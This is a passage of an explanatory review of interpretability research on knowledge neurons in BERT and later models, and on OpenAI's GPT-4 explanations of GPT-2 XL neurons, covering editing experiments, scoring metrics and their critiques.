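To check the neurons on ordinary text, Dai and colleagues collected passages from the web. They blanked out the answer in passages that contained both the subject and the answer of a fact, and random words in passages that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer. The average activation of a fact's neurons was 0.485 on the first kind of passage, 0.019 on the second and −0.018 on random text. The average activation of the baseline neurons differed much less across the three, at 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244.

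This is good evidence that the neurons are selective, and it comes from text that wasn't used to choose them. But the comparison changes both whether the passage is likely to state the fact and what kind of word is missing. A neuron that responded whenever the name of a city was missing would also do well on facts about capitals.

Individual examples also suggest that the neurons store facts. The two neurons for Ireland's capital averaged an activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence praising Dublin as a destination. Christiano found a similar example in the paper's first version unsurprising. The method had selected neurons that respond to a country, its capital and the word "capital" together, so removing one of the three should lower the activation whether or not the neuron stores the fact.

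### Rewriting a fact

The most striking experiment tried to replace one answer with another. Dai and colleagues first excluded neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. They then changed the output weights v of each remaining neuron:

new v = v − t + 8t′

where t is the vector that BERT uses for the old answer and t′ the vector for the new one. They tried this on ten facts per relation that BERT had already learned, changing about four neurons each time, and compared it with the same edit to random neurons.

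Editing the knowledge neurons changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases. The new answer was the intended one in 34.4% of all cases and some third word in 14.1%. Edits to random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one. Unlike the suppression test, this experiment counted answers, and a success rate of about a third from editing so few neurons is a real effect. But the method still fails to correct a fact about two times in three, and Dai and colleagues presented it only as a proof of concept.

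*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* reports mixed side effects from editing neurons, measured as increases in perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A perplexity of 50 means the model typically gives the right word a probability of 1 in 50. On other prompts with the same relation, perplexity rose by 8.4 after edits to knowledge neurons and by 10.1 after edits to random ones. On prompts with different relations, it rose by 7.2 after edits to knowledge neurons and by 4.3 after edits to random ones.

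A successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the neuron. As Christiano pointed out, adding a large multiple of the vector for "Paris" to the output weights of any strongly active neuron should make "Paris" more likely. Random neurons are a weak control because many may be nearly inactive on the prompt, and then changing their output weights does little. Editing other neurons that were equally active would have been a fairer comparison.

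### Erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues also tried to remove whole relations that often involve personal information. For each of four relations, they zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
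| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The damage was much greater for the erased relation than for the others, so the neurons do matter more for that relation. But "erasing" is too strong a word. If these figures refer to the missing word, as they appear to, BERT gave the right birthplace a typical probability of about 1 in 1,450 beforehand, so there was little to erase. For citizenship, the relation BERT predicted best, the typical probability only fell from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. The experiment didn't compare these effects with those of erasing 20 random neurons, and the results don't include the number of answers that changed.

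The first version of the paper did measure accuracy, which fell by about half on an erased relation, according to Christiano's reply. But in that version Dai and colleagues used the vector for an unknown word instead of zeros, and Christiano suspected that this might damage the model more generally.

### The missing comparison with things that are not facts

All of these experiments used facts with single-word answers. Dai and colleagues wrote that their method would also apply to other kinds of knowledge, but they kept to facts because facts are easier to evaluate.

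That choice left out the control most relevant to their thesis. The method identifies neurons that influence a chosen word across several sentences, but neither the formula nor the filter requires that word to complete a fact, so it could be a word determined by grammar alone. If the method found similarly small and influential sets of neurons for such words, its success with facts would show that a few neurons can change BERT's choice of word, but not that those neurons store knowledge. Other researchers later ran that comparison.

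## Whether knowledge neurons store facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the missing comparison in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by applying Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. They were testing what they call the knowledge neuron thesis, the idea that a language model recalls facts from key–value memories in its MLP layers, so changing the weights or activations there controls which facts the model states.

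### The same search applied to grammar

Grammar makes a cleaner test than facts because the wrong answer is well defined. Any other city would be a wrong answer for Canada's capital, while the only mistake to test in "those horses" is "that horses". Niu and colleagues used BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ as little as possible. One set has 1,000 pairs, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and contains 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those". They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences, giving each the equivalent of 1,000 paraphrases. They then scored the neurons with integrated gradients and narrowed them down using Dai and colleagues' thresholds.

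In BERT, the search selected neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those". It selected neuron 2096 in layer 10 for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of combinations with "that". It never selected either neuron for words of the opposite grammatical number.

Silencing the plural neuron made plural words before the noun less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words that had not been used to find the neuron, such as "two", "several" and "various". In one example that Niu and colleagues plot, the probability of "this" rose to about four times its original value and that of "those" fell by about 60%.

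Besides this pair, the search selected a neuron in layer 11 for about nine in ten combinations with "this" or "that" and 3% of those with "these". The researchers left that neuron out because silencing it did not separate singular from plural well. When the missing word was the noun instead of the determiner, the search returned more than 20 neurons for singular nouns alone. The two-neuron result may therefore depend on having only four possible answers.

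The search also found small sets of neurons for subject–verb agreement in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. In GPT-2, it found the same five neurons for singular verbs even when another noun stood between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Silencing them lowered the probability of singular verbs and hardly affected plural ones. The effects were weaker in Llama 2, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

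To compare grammar with facts, they measured how similar the neuron scores were from one prompt to the next:

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

Each of the n prompts gives a vector of neuron scores, scaled to length 1, and σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix made of these vectors. The result is 1 if all the vectors are the same and 0 if they are all perpendicular to each other. For two prompts whose vectors are less than 90° apart, it equals the cosine of the angle between them.

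In BERT, the determiner sets scored between 0.55 and 0.67, well inside the range for factual relations (0.21 to 0.87). The ranges also overlapped in Llama 2, but not in GPT-2, where the grammar sets scored between 0.15 and 0.24 and every factual relation scored higher. Niu and colleagues' conclusion that grammar and facts are equally localised therefore fits BERT, the model Dai and colleagues based their claim on, better than GPT-2.

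Dai and colleagues also found their knowledge neurons mostly in BERT's last layers. The grammar neurons were in the same layers, so being in those layers doesn't show that a neuron stores a fact.

### How often the answer changes

Niu and colleagues then counted how often the model's choice changed, which Dai and colleagues had not done in their suppression test. The table shows the share of sentence pairs for which BERT preferred the grammatical word.

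| Sentences | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 100% | 94.8% |
| With irregular nouns | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| With an adjective in between | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| With an adjective and irregular nouns | 97.4% | 95.4% |

The edits greatly shifted probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests that Yao and colleagues published in 2023 on two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J. On one set of facts, knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer 22.5% of the time in T5-XL and 11.3% in GPT-J. On the other, the rates were 47.9% and 1.7%. Dai and colleagues' rate of 34.4% in BERT is within that range.

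Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons concentrate a lot of information but the rest of the model determines the final answer. Low success rates make editing these neurons an unreliable way to correct facts. They are weaker evidence about whether the neurons store facts, because a model that holds the same information in several places could lose one copy and still answer correctly.

### ROME, and whether an edited fact carries over

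In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had proposed a version of the thesis that concerns whole layers. They located facts by causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's vectors, which usually makes it answer wrongly. They then copied internal vectors from the clean run into the noisy one to see which restored the right answer. On average, the MLP layers that mattered most were in the early to middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, changes the output weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer about the subject. As *But is it really in Rome?* explains, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can use the new location in other prompts that name the tower.

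ROME is much more reliable than editing a few neurons. In Niu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, it produced the intended answer 96% to 100% of the time. That makes it a better method for asking whether an edit changes a fact or only a form of words. They devised two tests:

- **The converse.** A model edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. Across 937 facts about capitals, the new answer to the converse became more probable than the old one only 24% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the edit.
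- **Synonyms.** After an edit that moves Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, "Anaxagoras is a" should continue with "linguist" rather than "philosopher". Across 568 such facts, it did so 52% to 58% of the time.

Individual examples show how narrow an edit's effect can be. After GPT-2 XL was edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Another edit changed the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". It also changed the verb after "The authors near the dancers", but not after "The pilots near the dancers".

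Yao and colleagues had already found that edits carry over to simple rewordings about 90% of the time, but to a fact's consequences only about 50%. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also change the city where he lived as a student from Dublin to Boston.

The converse test is demanding because the model has also learned that Rome is the capital of Italy, and an edit to Canada leaves that association in place to compete with the new one. Failing the test shows that ROME changes an association that works in one direction. The model could still store facts, just as a phone book stores numbers even though nobody can use it to look up a name from a number. Niu and colleagues ran these two tests only on ROME, so the results are only indirect evidence about knowledge neurons.

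### Patterns of word use, or knowledge

Niu and colleagues argue that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which words occur together. These patterns often resemble rules of grammar or facts about the world but don't match either exactly. The best evidence they give is that silencing BERT's plural neuron made the word "scattered" less likely. Grammar allows "scattered" before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but the word occurs more often with plurals. The neuron therefore follows usage, which mostly agrees with the grammatical rule.

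A neuron linking "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" could work in the same way. Text that states the fact uses those words together, so the model would complete "The capital of Ireland is" with the same answer whether the neuron stored the fact or a pattern of word use. Distinguishing the two requires prompts that leave out the usual words but can still be answered from the fact, which was the purpose of the synonym and converse tests.

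The grammar experiment shows that Dai and colleagues' search is not specific to facts. It also finds neurons for grammar, so being found by it is no evidence that a neuron stores a fact. But the neurons it finds could still store facts, so the case against storage has to rest on how edited models behave.

Part of the dispute is over the word "knowledge". If storing a fact only means containing something the model needs in order to state it, then some knowledge neurons may qualify. Niu and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model that knows a dentist treats toothaches must also know that a dentist treats tooth pain. This standard is the relevant one for the uses that made knowledge neurons attractive. For example, an attempt to delete a private address from a model has failed if the model still gives the address when the question is reworded.

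### Locating a fact does not tell you where to edit it

Dai and colleagues, like many others, supported their claim about location by editing the location and checking that the output changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined that inference. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured two things for each fact at a range of layers. One was the tracing effect, the share of the right answer's lost probability that causal tracing restores. The other was how well a ROME edit at that layer worked:

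rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.10 to 0.91, the score is 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.90.

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

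One weakness of the ROME figures is that there was little variation in success to predict, since the average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, in which the choice of layer explained much less. Even there, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

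Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think causal tracing reveals where a model carries factual information, which they consider a different question from where to intervene.

Their result means that neither Dai and colleagues' successful edits nor the low success rates that Niu and colleagues cite show whether the facts were in the edited neurons.

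Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location in a model. In one of their examples, the best edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model towards the desired behaviour. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

The choice of neurons can still matter in practice. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) presents a method for editing facts through individual neurons and reports that it works less well when the neurons are chosen at random. The two findings are compatible, because a fixed editing procedure may need well-chosen neurons, while an edit optimised for its location can work with almost any neurons.

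### Several sets of neurons for one fact

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), Chen, Cao and colleagues kept the idea of knowledge neurons but dropped the assumption that each fact has one small set. They proposed that several neurons can store the same fact, and called these degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different parts that can do the same job. To find them, they silenced each of a fact's knowledge neurons separately and kept those whose silencing did not lower the answer's probability much. They then silenced the remaining neurons in pairs. If silencing both neurons in a pair lowered the probability substantially, they counted the two as storing the same fact.

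Redundancy of this kind would explain why silencing a few neurons so rarely changes an answer. But the pair test can't distinguish two neurons that store copies of the same fact from two that contribute differently to an answer with more support than it needs. In both cases, the model would still give the answer with either neuron silenced, but not with both silenced.

In a later paper from the group, *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption more directly. They identified neurons separately for each wording of a fact in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then computed a consistency score, the number of neurons that appear for more than one wording divided by the number that appear for any. For example, if three wordings give the sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G}, only A recurs among the seven neurons, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14.

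With a fixed threshold for the score, all three search methods they tried classed 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B as inconsistent, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, and all three methods build on integrated gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The scores themselves are more informative. In Llama 3 8B, Dai and colleagues' method gave an average of 0.03 for the inconsistent facts and only 0.16 for the consistent ones. Dai and colleagues had kept only neurons that recurred across most wordings, a filter that hides this kind of variation.

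Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts from Llama 3 8B by zeroing the neurons' weights. Higher is better in the table's first three columns of results. The last row gives results for neurons whose scores were high on average and stable across wordings.

| Facts and neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
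|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, high and stable scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording barely changed the answers to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording worked better but badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that for most facts, the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact.

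The last row of the table fits that conclusion less well. If a modest set of neurons with stable scores can erase an "inconsistent" fact across wordings about as well as a consistent one, then the wordings must share some important neurons. The difference between the two kinds of fact seems to be more a matter of degree.

Chen and colleagues also infer that attention selects which neurons respond to a query, a role the original thesis left out. When they weakened the attention paid to the most strongly attended tokens, the activations of the query's own knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons changed little. The probability of the right answer also fell. They still defend the neuron as a unit of study because they consider it the most natural one and think it makes claims easier to check and use.

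### Tests since 2025: neurons for relations and entities

The original thesis, that a few neurons store each fact, now has little support outside BERT, and the evidence from BERT doesn't distinguish storage from influence. Researchers still use the search method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons related to a model's knowledge about social bias and then amplifies them to reduce biased output. This requires the neurons to influence the output, but not to store anything.

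*Darkness Visible*, by Peter Balogh, is the recent test most critical of the idea that knowledge neurons store facts. It applied the search for such neurons to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the prompts had unrelated answers such as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of eight percentage points. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and do not store the fact, which attention has already supplied by the time they act.

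Balogh leaves open whether that result extends to BERT, but it probably doesn't, because facts with different relations shared almost no neurons there. The rise is also odd, because a high positive score means that silencing the neuron by itself would lower the answer's probability. The rise suggests that the neurons interact when silenced together, or that the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores.

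Other studies find neurons that affect more than a single fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for neurons tied to a relation, whatever the subject. Silencing more of them damaged more facts, but the number needed to damage a fact varied widely. Some were also involved in other relations, and silencing some of the neurons for one relation improved the model's answers about others. Neurons like these would explain why Dai and colleagues found overlap between the neurons for facts with the same relation.

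The strongest recent evidence for a revised thesis concerns the subjects of facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, whose authors include Mor Geva of the key–value memory paper, searched seven models for neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama, whatever the prompt asks about it. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the name, rescaled them by each neuron's usual level and spread, and ranked neurons by

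stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

A neuron that averages 6 scores 72 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 12 if its standard deviation is 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the 200 entities tested. The neurons Dai and colleagues found were mostly in the last layers of the network.

The researchers then multiplied each entity's neuron by a negative number. For Obama, a factor of −3 cut a normalised measure of the model's recall from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found this selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. But reversing a neuron's sign is a harsher intervention than silencing it, because the neuron then pushes the model away from the entity. The result shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall fails without it.

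The reverse experiment is more persuasive. The researchers replaced the name in each question with "X", gave that position the average vector for an entity, and set the activation of one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions about those 131 entities, all questions the model could answer when given the name. The right answer was among the model's top five guesses 63.3% of the time with the correct neuron, 1.8% with another entity's neuron and 1.8% with the average vector alone. The success rate is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity. But another entity's neuron is a much stronger control than the random neurons Dai and colleagues used, because it has the same role for a different entity.

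The same neuron usually came up for misspellings of Obama's name, and the researchers found similar stability for acronyms such as FBI and for Paris in several languages. ROME edits lacked this kind of robustness in the synonym test. The neuron seems to supply the subject's identity, which later parts of the model use to find a spouse or a birthplace, so it gives access to many facts without necessarily storing any of them. The evidence was weaker in the other six models, and all 200 entities were popular. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes recall as more spread out.

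All of these studies infer a fact's location from the model's behaviour, with no independent record to check the answer against. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that this makes many evaluations circular. Comparing a new search method's results with those of an older one shows whether the two agree, but both could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the information themselves. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chang and colleagues that trains only chosen neurons on a passage, so that its location is known, and a second benchmark that tests deletion. Search methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorised passage, but removing those neurons often damaged the model's memory of other passages too. *LACUNA* applies the same idea to individual weights, choosing which ones will store the data before training the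 model on it.

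## GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4, the company's newest model at the time, to write a short explanation of what each MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. GPT-2 XL is an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. This approach covers every MLP neuron, whereas searches for knowledge neurons start from chosen facts and miss the neurons unrelated to them.

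Geva and colleagues had needed graduate students to read passages for just 160 neurons. OpenAI argued in its summary of the GPT-4 work that people cannot do this for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, but that an automated method would improve as the models writing the explanations improved. OpenAI's long-term aim was to find safety problems, such as dishonesty, in its largest models.

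GPT-4 also helped to score the explanations, so every neuron came with an explanation and a score. Much of the later dispute is about what that score measures.

### How an explanation gets its score

Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on text from its own training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who later re-ran the method, describe this text as 60,000 random 64-token excerpts in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations. (Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 instead.) The prompt listed each token next to its activation and included a few worked examples for other neurons. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation, such as "words for movement on foot".

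In the next step, GPT-4 acted as a simulator. It received the explanation and some excerpts without their activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations:

score = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

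Suppose the explanation is "words for movement on foot" and the text has only five tokens:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| He | 0 | 0 |
| ran | 9 | 10 |
| out | 1 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| danced | 5 | 10 |

The real activations average 3 and the predicted ones average 4. Multiplying each token's two deviations from these averages and summing the products gives 12 + 36 + 8 + 12 + 12 = 80. The squared deviations add up to 62 for the real activations and 120 for the predicted ones, so the score is 80 / √(62 × 120), or about 0.93. Halving all the predictions would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

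Now suppose the neuron responds only to "ran", with an activation of 10, and the predictions stay the same. The score falls to 0.61. But if the text had not included "danced", the score would have been a perfect 1, even though the explanation would have been just as wrong.

### Scoring by substitution

Correlation treats every token alike, whether or not the neuron affects the model's output there. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a stricter measure, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much this disturbs GPT-2 XL:

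ablation score = 1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the intact model's next-token probabilities on text x. In the numerator, neuron n is set to the simulator's predictions s(x), and in the denominator it is fixed at its average activation μ. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the positions in the text. E is the average over texts.

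If fixing the neuron at its average activation shifts the probabilities by 0.010 and using the predicted activations shifts them by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010, or 0.6. An explanation scores 0 if its predictions shift the probabilities as much as the average does, and below 0 if they shift them more.

Ablation scores take a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation scores, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing explanations that only GPT-4 could use.

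Even an ablation score tests only whether the predicted activations are accurate enough to replace the real ones, not whether the explanation describes what the neuron does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be part of a sentence counter. The explanation "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

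### Why the choice of text changes the score

Most neurons fire rarely, which makes random text a poor test. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that it never fires in five random excerpts of 64 tokens, in which case the simulator has nothing to predict.

Bills and colleagues therefore also used top-and-random scoring, which combines excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. Huang and colleagues describe a set of ten excerpts, five of each kind. This mix guarantees that the neuron fires on some of the text, but it makes the test easier because much of the variation in activation is then between a few very high values and many near zero. An explanation can predict that contrast without predicting any intermediate values correctly.

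Top-and-random scoring raises scores the most for polysemantic neurons. For the invented neuron that fired on months and chess moves, the explanation "names of months" would score well on the top excerpts and badly on random text about chess. Atkinson and Feucht explain that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, so top-and-random scores deliberately leave out this difficulty to show how well the method would work if researchers had solved polysemanticity.

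A later analysis of OpenAI's data suggests that looking only at neurons' strongest activations also makes them seem more uniform than they are. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each of the 12,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL's first two layers. They ranked each neuron's tokens by activation and measured how similar each one was to the next. In the first layer, the average similarity was 0.38 overall but reached 0.48 among the most strongly activating tokens. In the second layer, the figures were 0.42 and 0.55. Similarity rose with activation for at least 80% of the neurons in each layer, although the trend was statistically significant for fewer than half.

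According to Pichat and colleagues, the OpenAI team found that five top excerpts were enough and that adding weaker activations lowered the scores. EleutherAI, a research group that tested explanations of learned features in 2024, found instead that explanations did better when the explainer had seen examples from the whole range of activations. The difference probably comes from the tests, since EleutherAI also scored its explanations across the whole range, whereas a test weighted towards top examples favours explanations written from them.

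This affects how to read every score in the project. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation itself is a sound measure because it reliably penalises explanations that are too broad or too narrow. Top-and-random sampling failed the same checks, and they advise against relying on it alone.

### Most explanations scored poorly

Pichat and colleagues give the mean score as 0.15. Predictions that correlate with a neuron's activations at 0.15 account for about 2% of their variation. Lee and colleagues found a similar average, 0.12, for a random sample of neurons, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations.

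OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the released data, or roughly one neuron in 180. OpenAI said most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers.

Some neurons responded to more than a single word. Pichat and colleagues list several examples:

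- a neuron for "had" in hypothetical statements, about how things might have gone
- a neuron for "together", but only after "get"
- a neuron for a break in a pattern, such as the 5 in "1, 2, 3, 5"
- a neuron that responds when the next word is likely to be "from", whatever the current word is.

The researchers found some of these by comparing each explanation with a lookup table that stores the neuron's average activation for each token. The table ignores context, so if the explanation predicts the neuron's activations better than the table does, the neuron is probably responding to more than individual tokens.

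Explanation scores were lower in later layers. They also fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models, which it thought might be because later layers are harder to explain. Larger explainer models raised the scores, but only slowly. To check the largest models, as intended, the method needs explainers that improve faster than the models they explain become harder to describe.

The data also contained an error. In August 2023, OpenAI disclosed in its code repository (copied by Ecosyste.ms) that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of the model's nonlinearity. In GPT-2 Small, this changed the activations by a median of 0.009, and by more than 0.17 in one case in a thousand. The model behaved almost identically with either version, so the error is unlikely to explain the low scores.

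### Directions chosen to be easy to explain

If neurons are the wrong units, some other direction in the same layer might be easier to describe. Bills and colleagues tested this in layer 10. They started with a random direction, which mixes all the layer's neurons in random proportions. They then alternated between two steps. First, GPT-4 explained the direction and predicted its activations in the usual way. Then the researchers kept those predictions fixed and adjusted the proportions to raise the correlation between the direction's real and predicted activations. They could use the same gradient methods that train networks, because the correlation changes smoothly with the proportions.

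The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons scored lower than 0.718.

The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the procedure adjusts each one to fit its explanation, while the neurons are left unchanged. But it shows that GPT-4 could write accurate explanations, by this measure, when something in the layer was easy to explain, so GPT-4's limitations can't fully explain the neurons' low scores. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the layer's activity such directions would cover, or whether GPT-2 XL uses them. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to search for better directions on a much larger scale.

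### An audit of the highest-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested the best explanations by sampling 300 neurons from the about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron activated on text that fit its explanation, and whether the text that activated it fit the explanation.

To test whether the neuron fired on everything the explanation covered, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To test whether the neuron fired on anything else, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fitted the explanation. They checked the results by hand and removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

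The average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the words that should have activated a neuron did not. For example, one neuron with the explanation "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The average recall was 0.50, so the explanations did not cover half of the neurons' firing in the test. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained information about the neurons they described.

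F1 was also nearly unrelated to the explanation score, with a correlation of about −0.1. But all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and two measures that agree well over a wide range can easily disagree within a narrow part of it. So although a score of 0.95 is no better a sign of a high F1 than 0.82, a score of 0.82 could still be a better sign than 0.1.

The two tests also treat weak activations differently. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, whereas a correlation depends mostly on strong activations. Some of the firing that the explanations missed may have been weak.

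### How a half-wrong explanation gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues used an invented neuron to show how an explanation can score well on one test and badly on the other. The neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as "year 2000 and 2001".

The score comes from five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", where the explanation is right. The mistake comes to light only if "2001" turns up somewhere. If a proportion p of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

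1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, this is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the simulator has no opportunity to make a wrong prediction, and the explanation can get a perfect score. In Huang and colleagues' test, half of the sentences generated from the explanation would contain "2001", so its precision would be 0.50.

The calculation covers only the random excerpts. A text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001, so this mistake would show up in the top excerpts more often than the formula implies. The same argument applies to any explanation that adds something rare to the neuron's real trigger. EleutherAI gives a similar example, a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but it would still get a high correlation if few test excerpts used "stop" in any other way.

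Whether this is a serious fault depends on what the explanation is for. As a summary of what the neuron does on typical text, "2000 and 2001" is nearly harmless because "2001" is rare. But a safety check has to hold on unusual inputs, where the score provides the least information. OpenAI warned that high-scoring explanations might fail badly on text unlike the text used to write them.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

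Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons in the way the explanations suggest. They used an interchange intervention, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different input. This allows a more specific prediction than ablating the neuron would.

Suppose the explanation is "years" and GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation. The model then processes the 2023 sentence again with that recorded activation in place of the neuron's own, and everything else proceeds as usual. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't determine the year in this task. In symbols, the claim is that

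output(b, with a set to its value on s) = output(s)

where a is the neuron, b is the sentence that the model processes and s is the sentence that supplies the activation. The share of sentence pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers ran such tests for six kinds of concept, including numbers, verbs, places and people's names, which together covered about 80,000 of the explanations. They used tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Each test used 256 pairs of sentences. Swapping one neuron at a time did not change the model's behaviour as predicted on any task they tried, so they swapped groups, from 1% of the neurons up to all of them.

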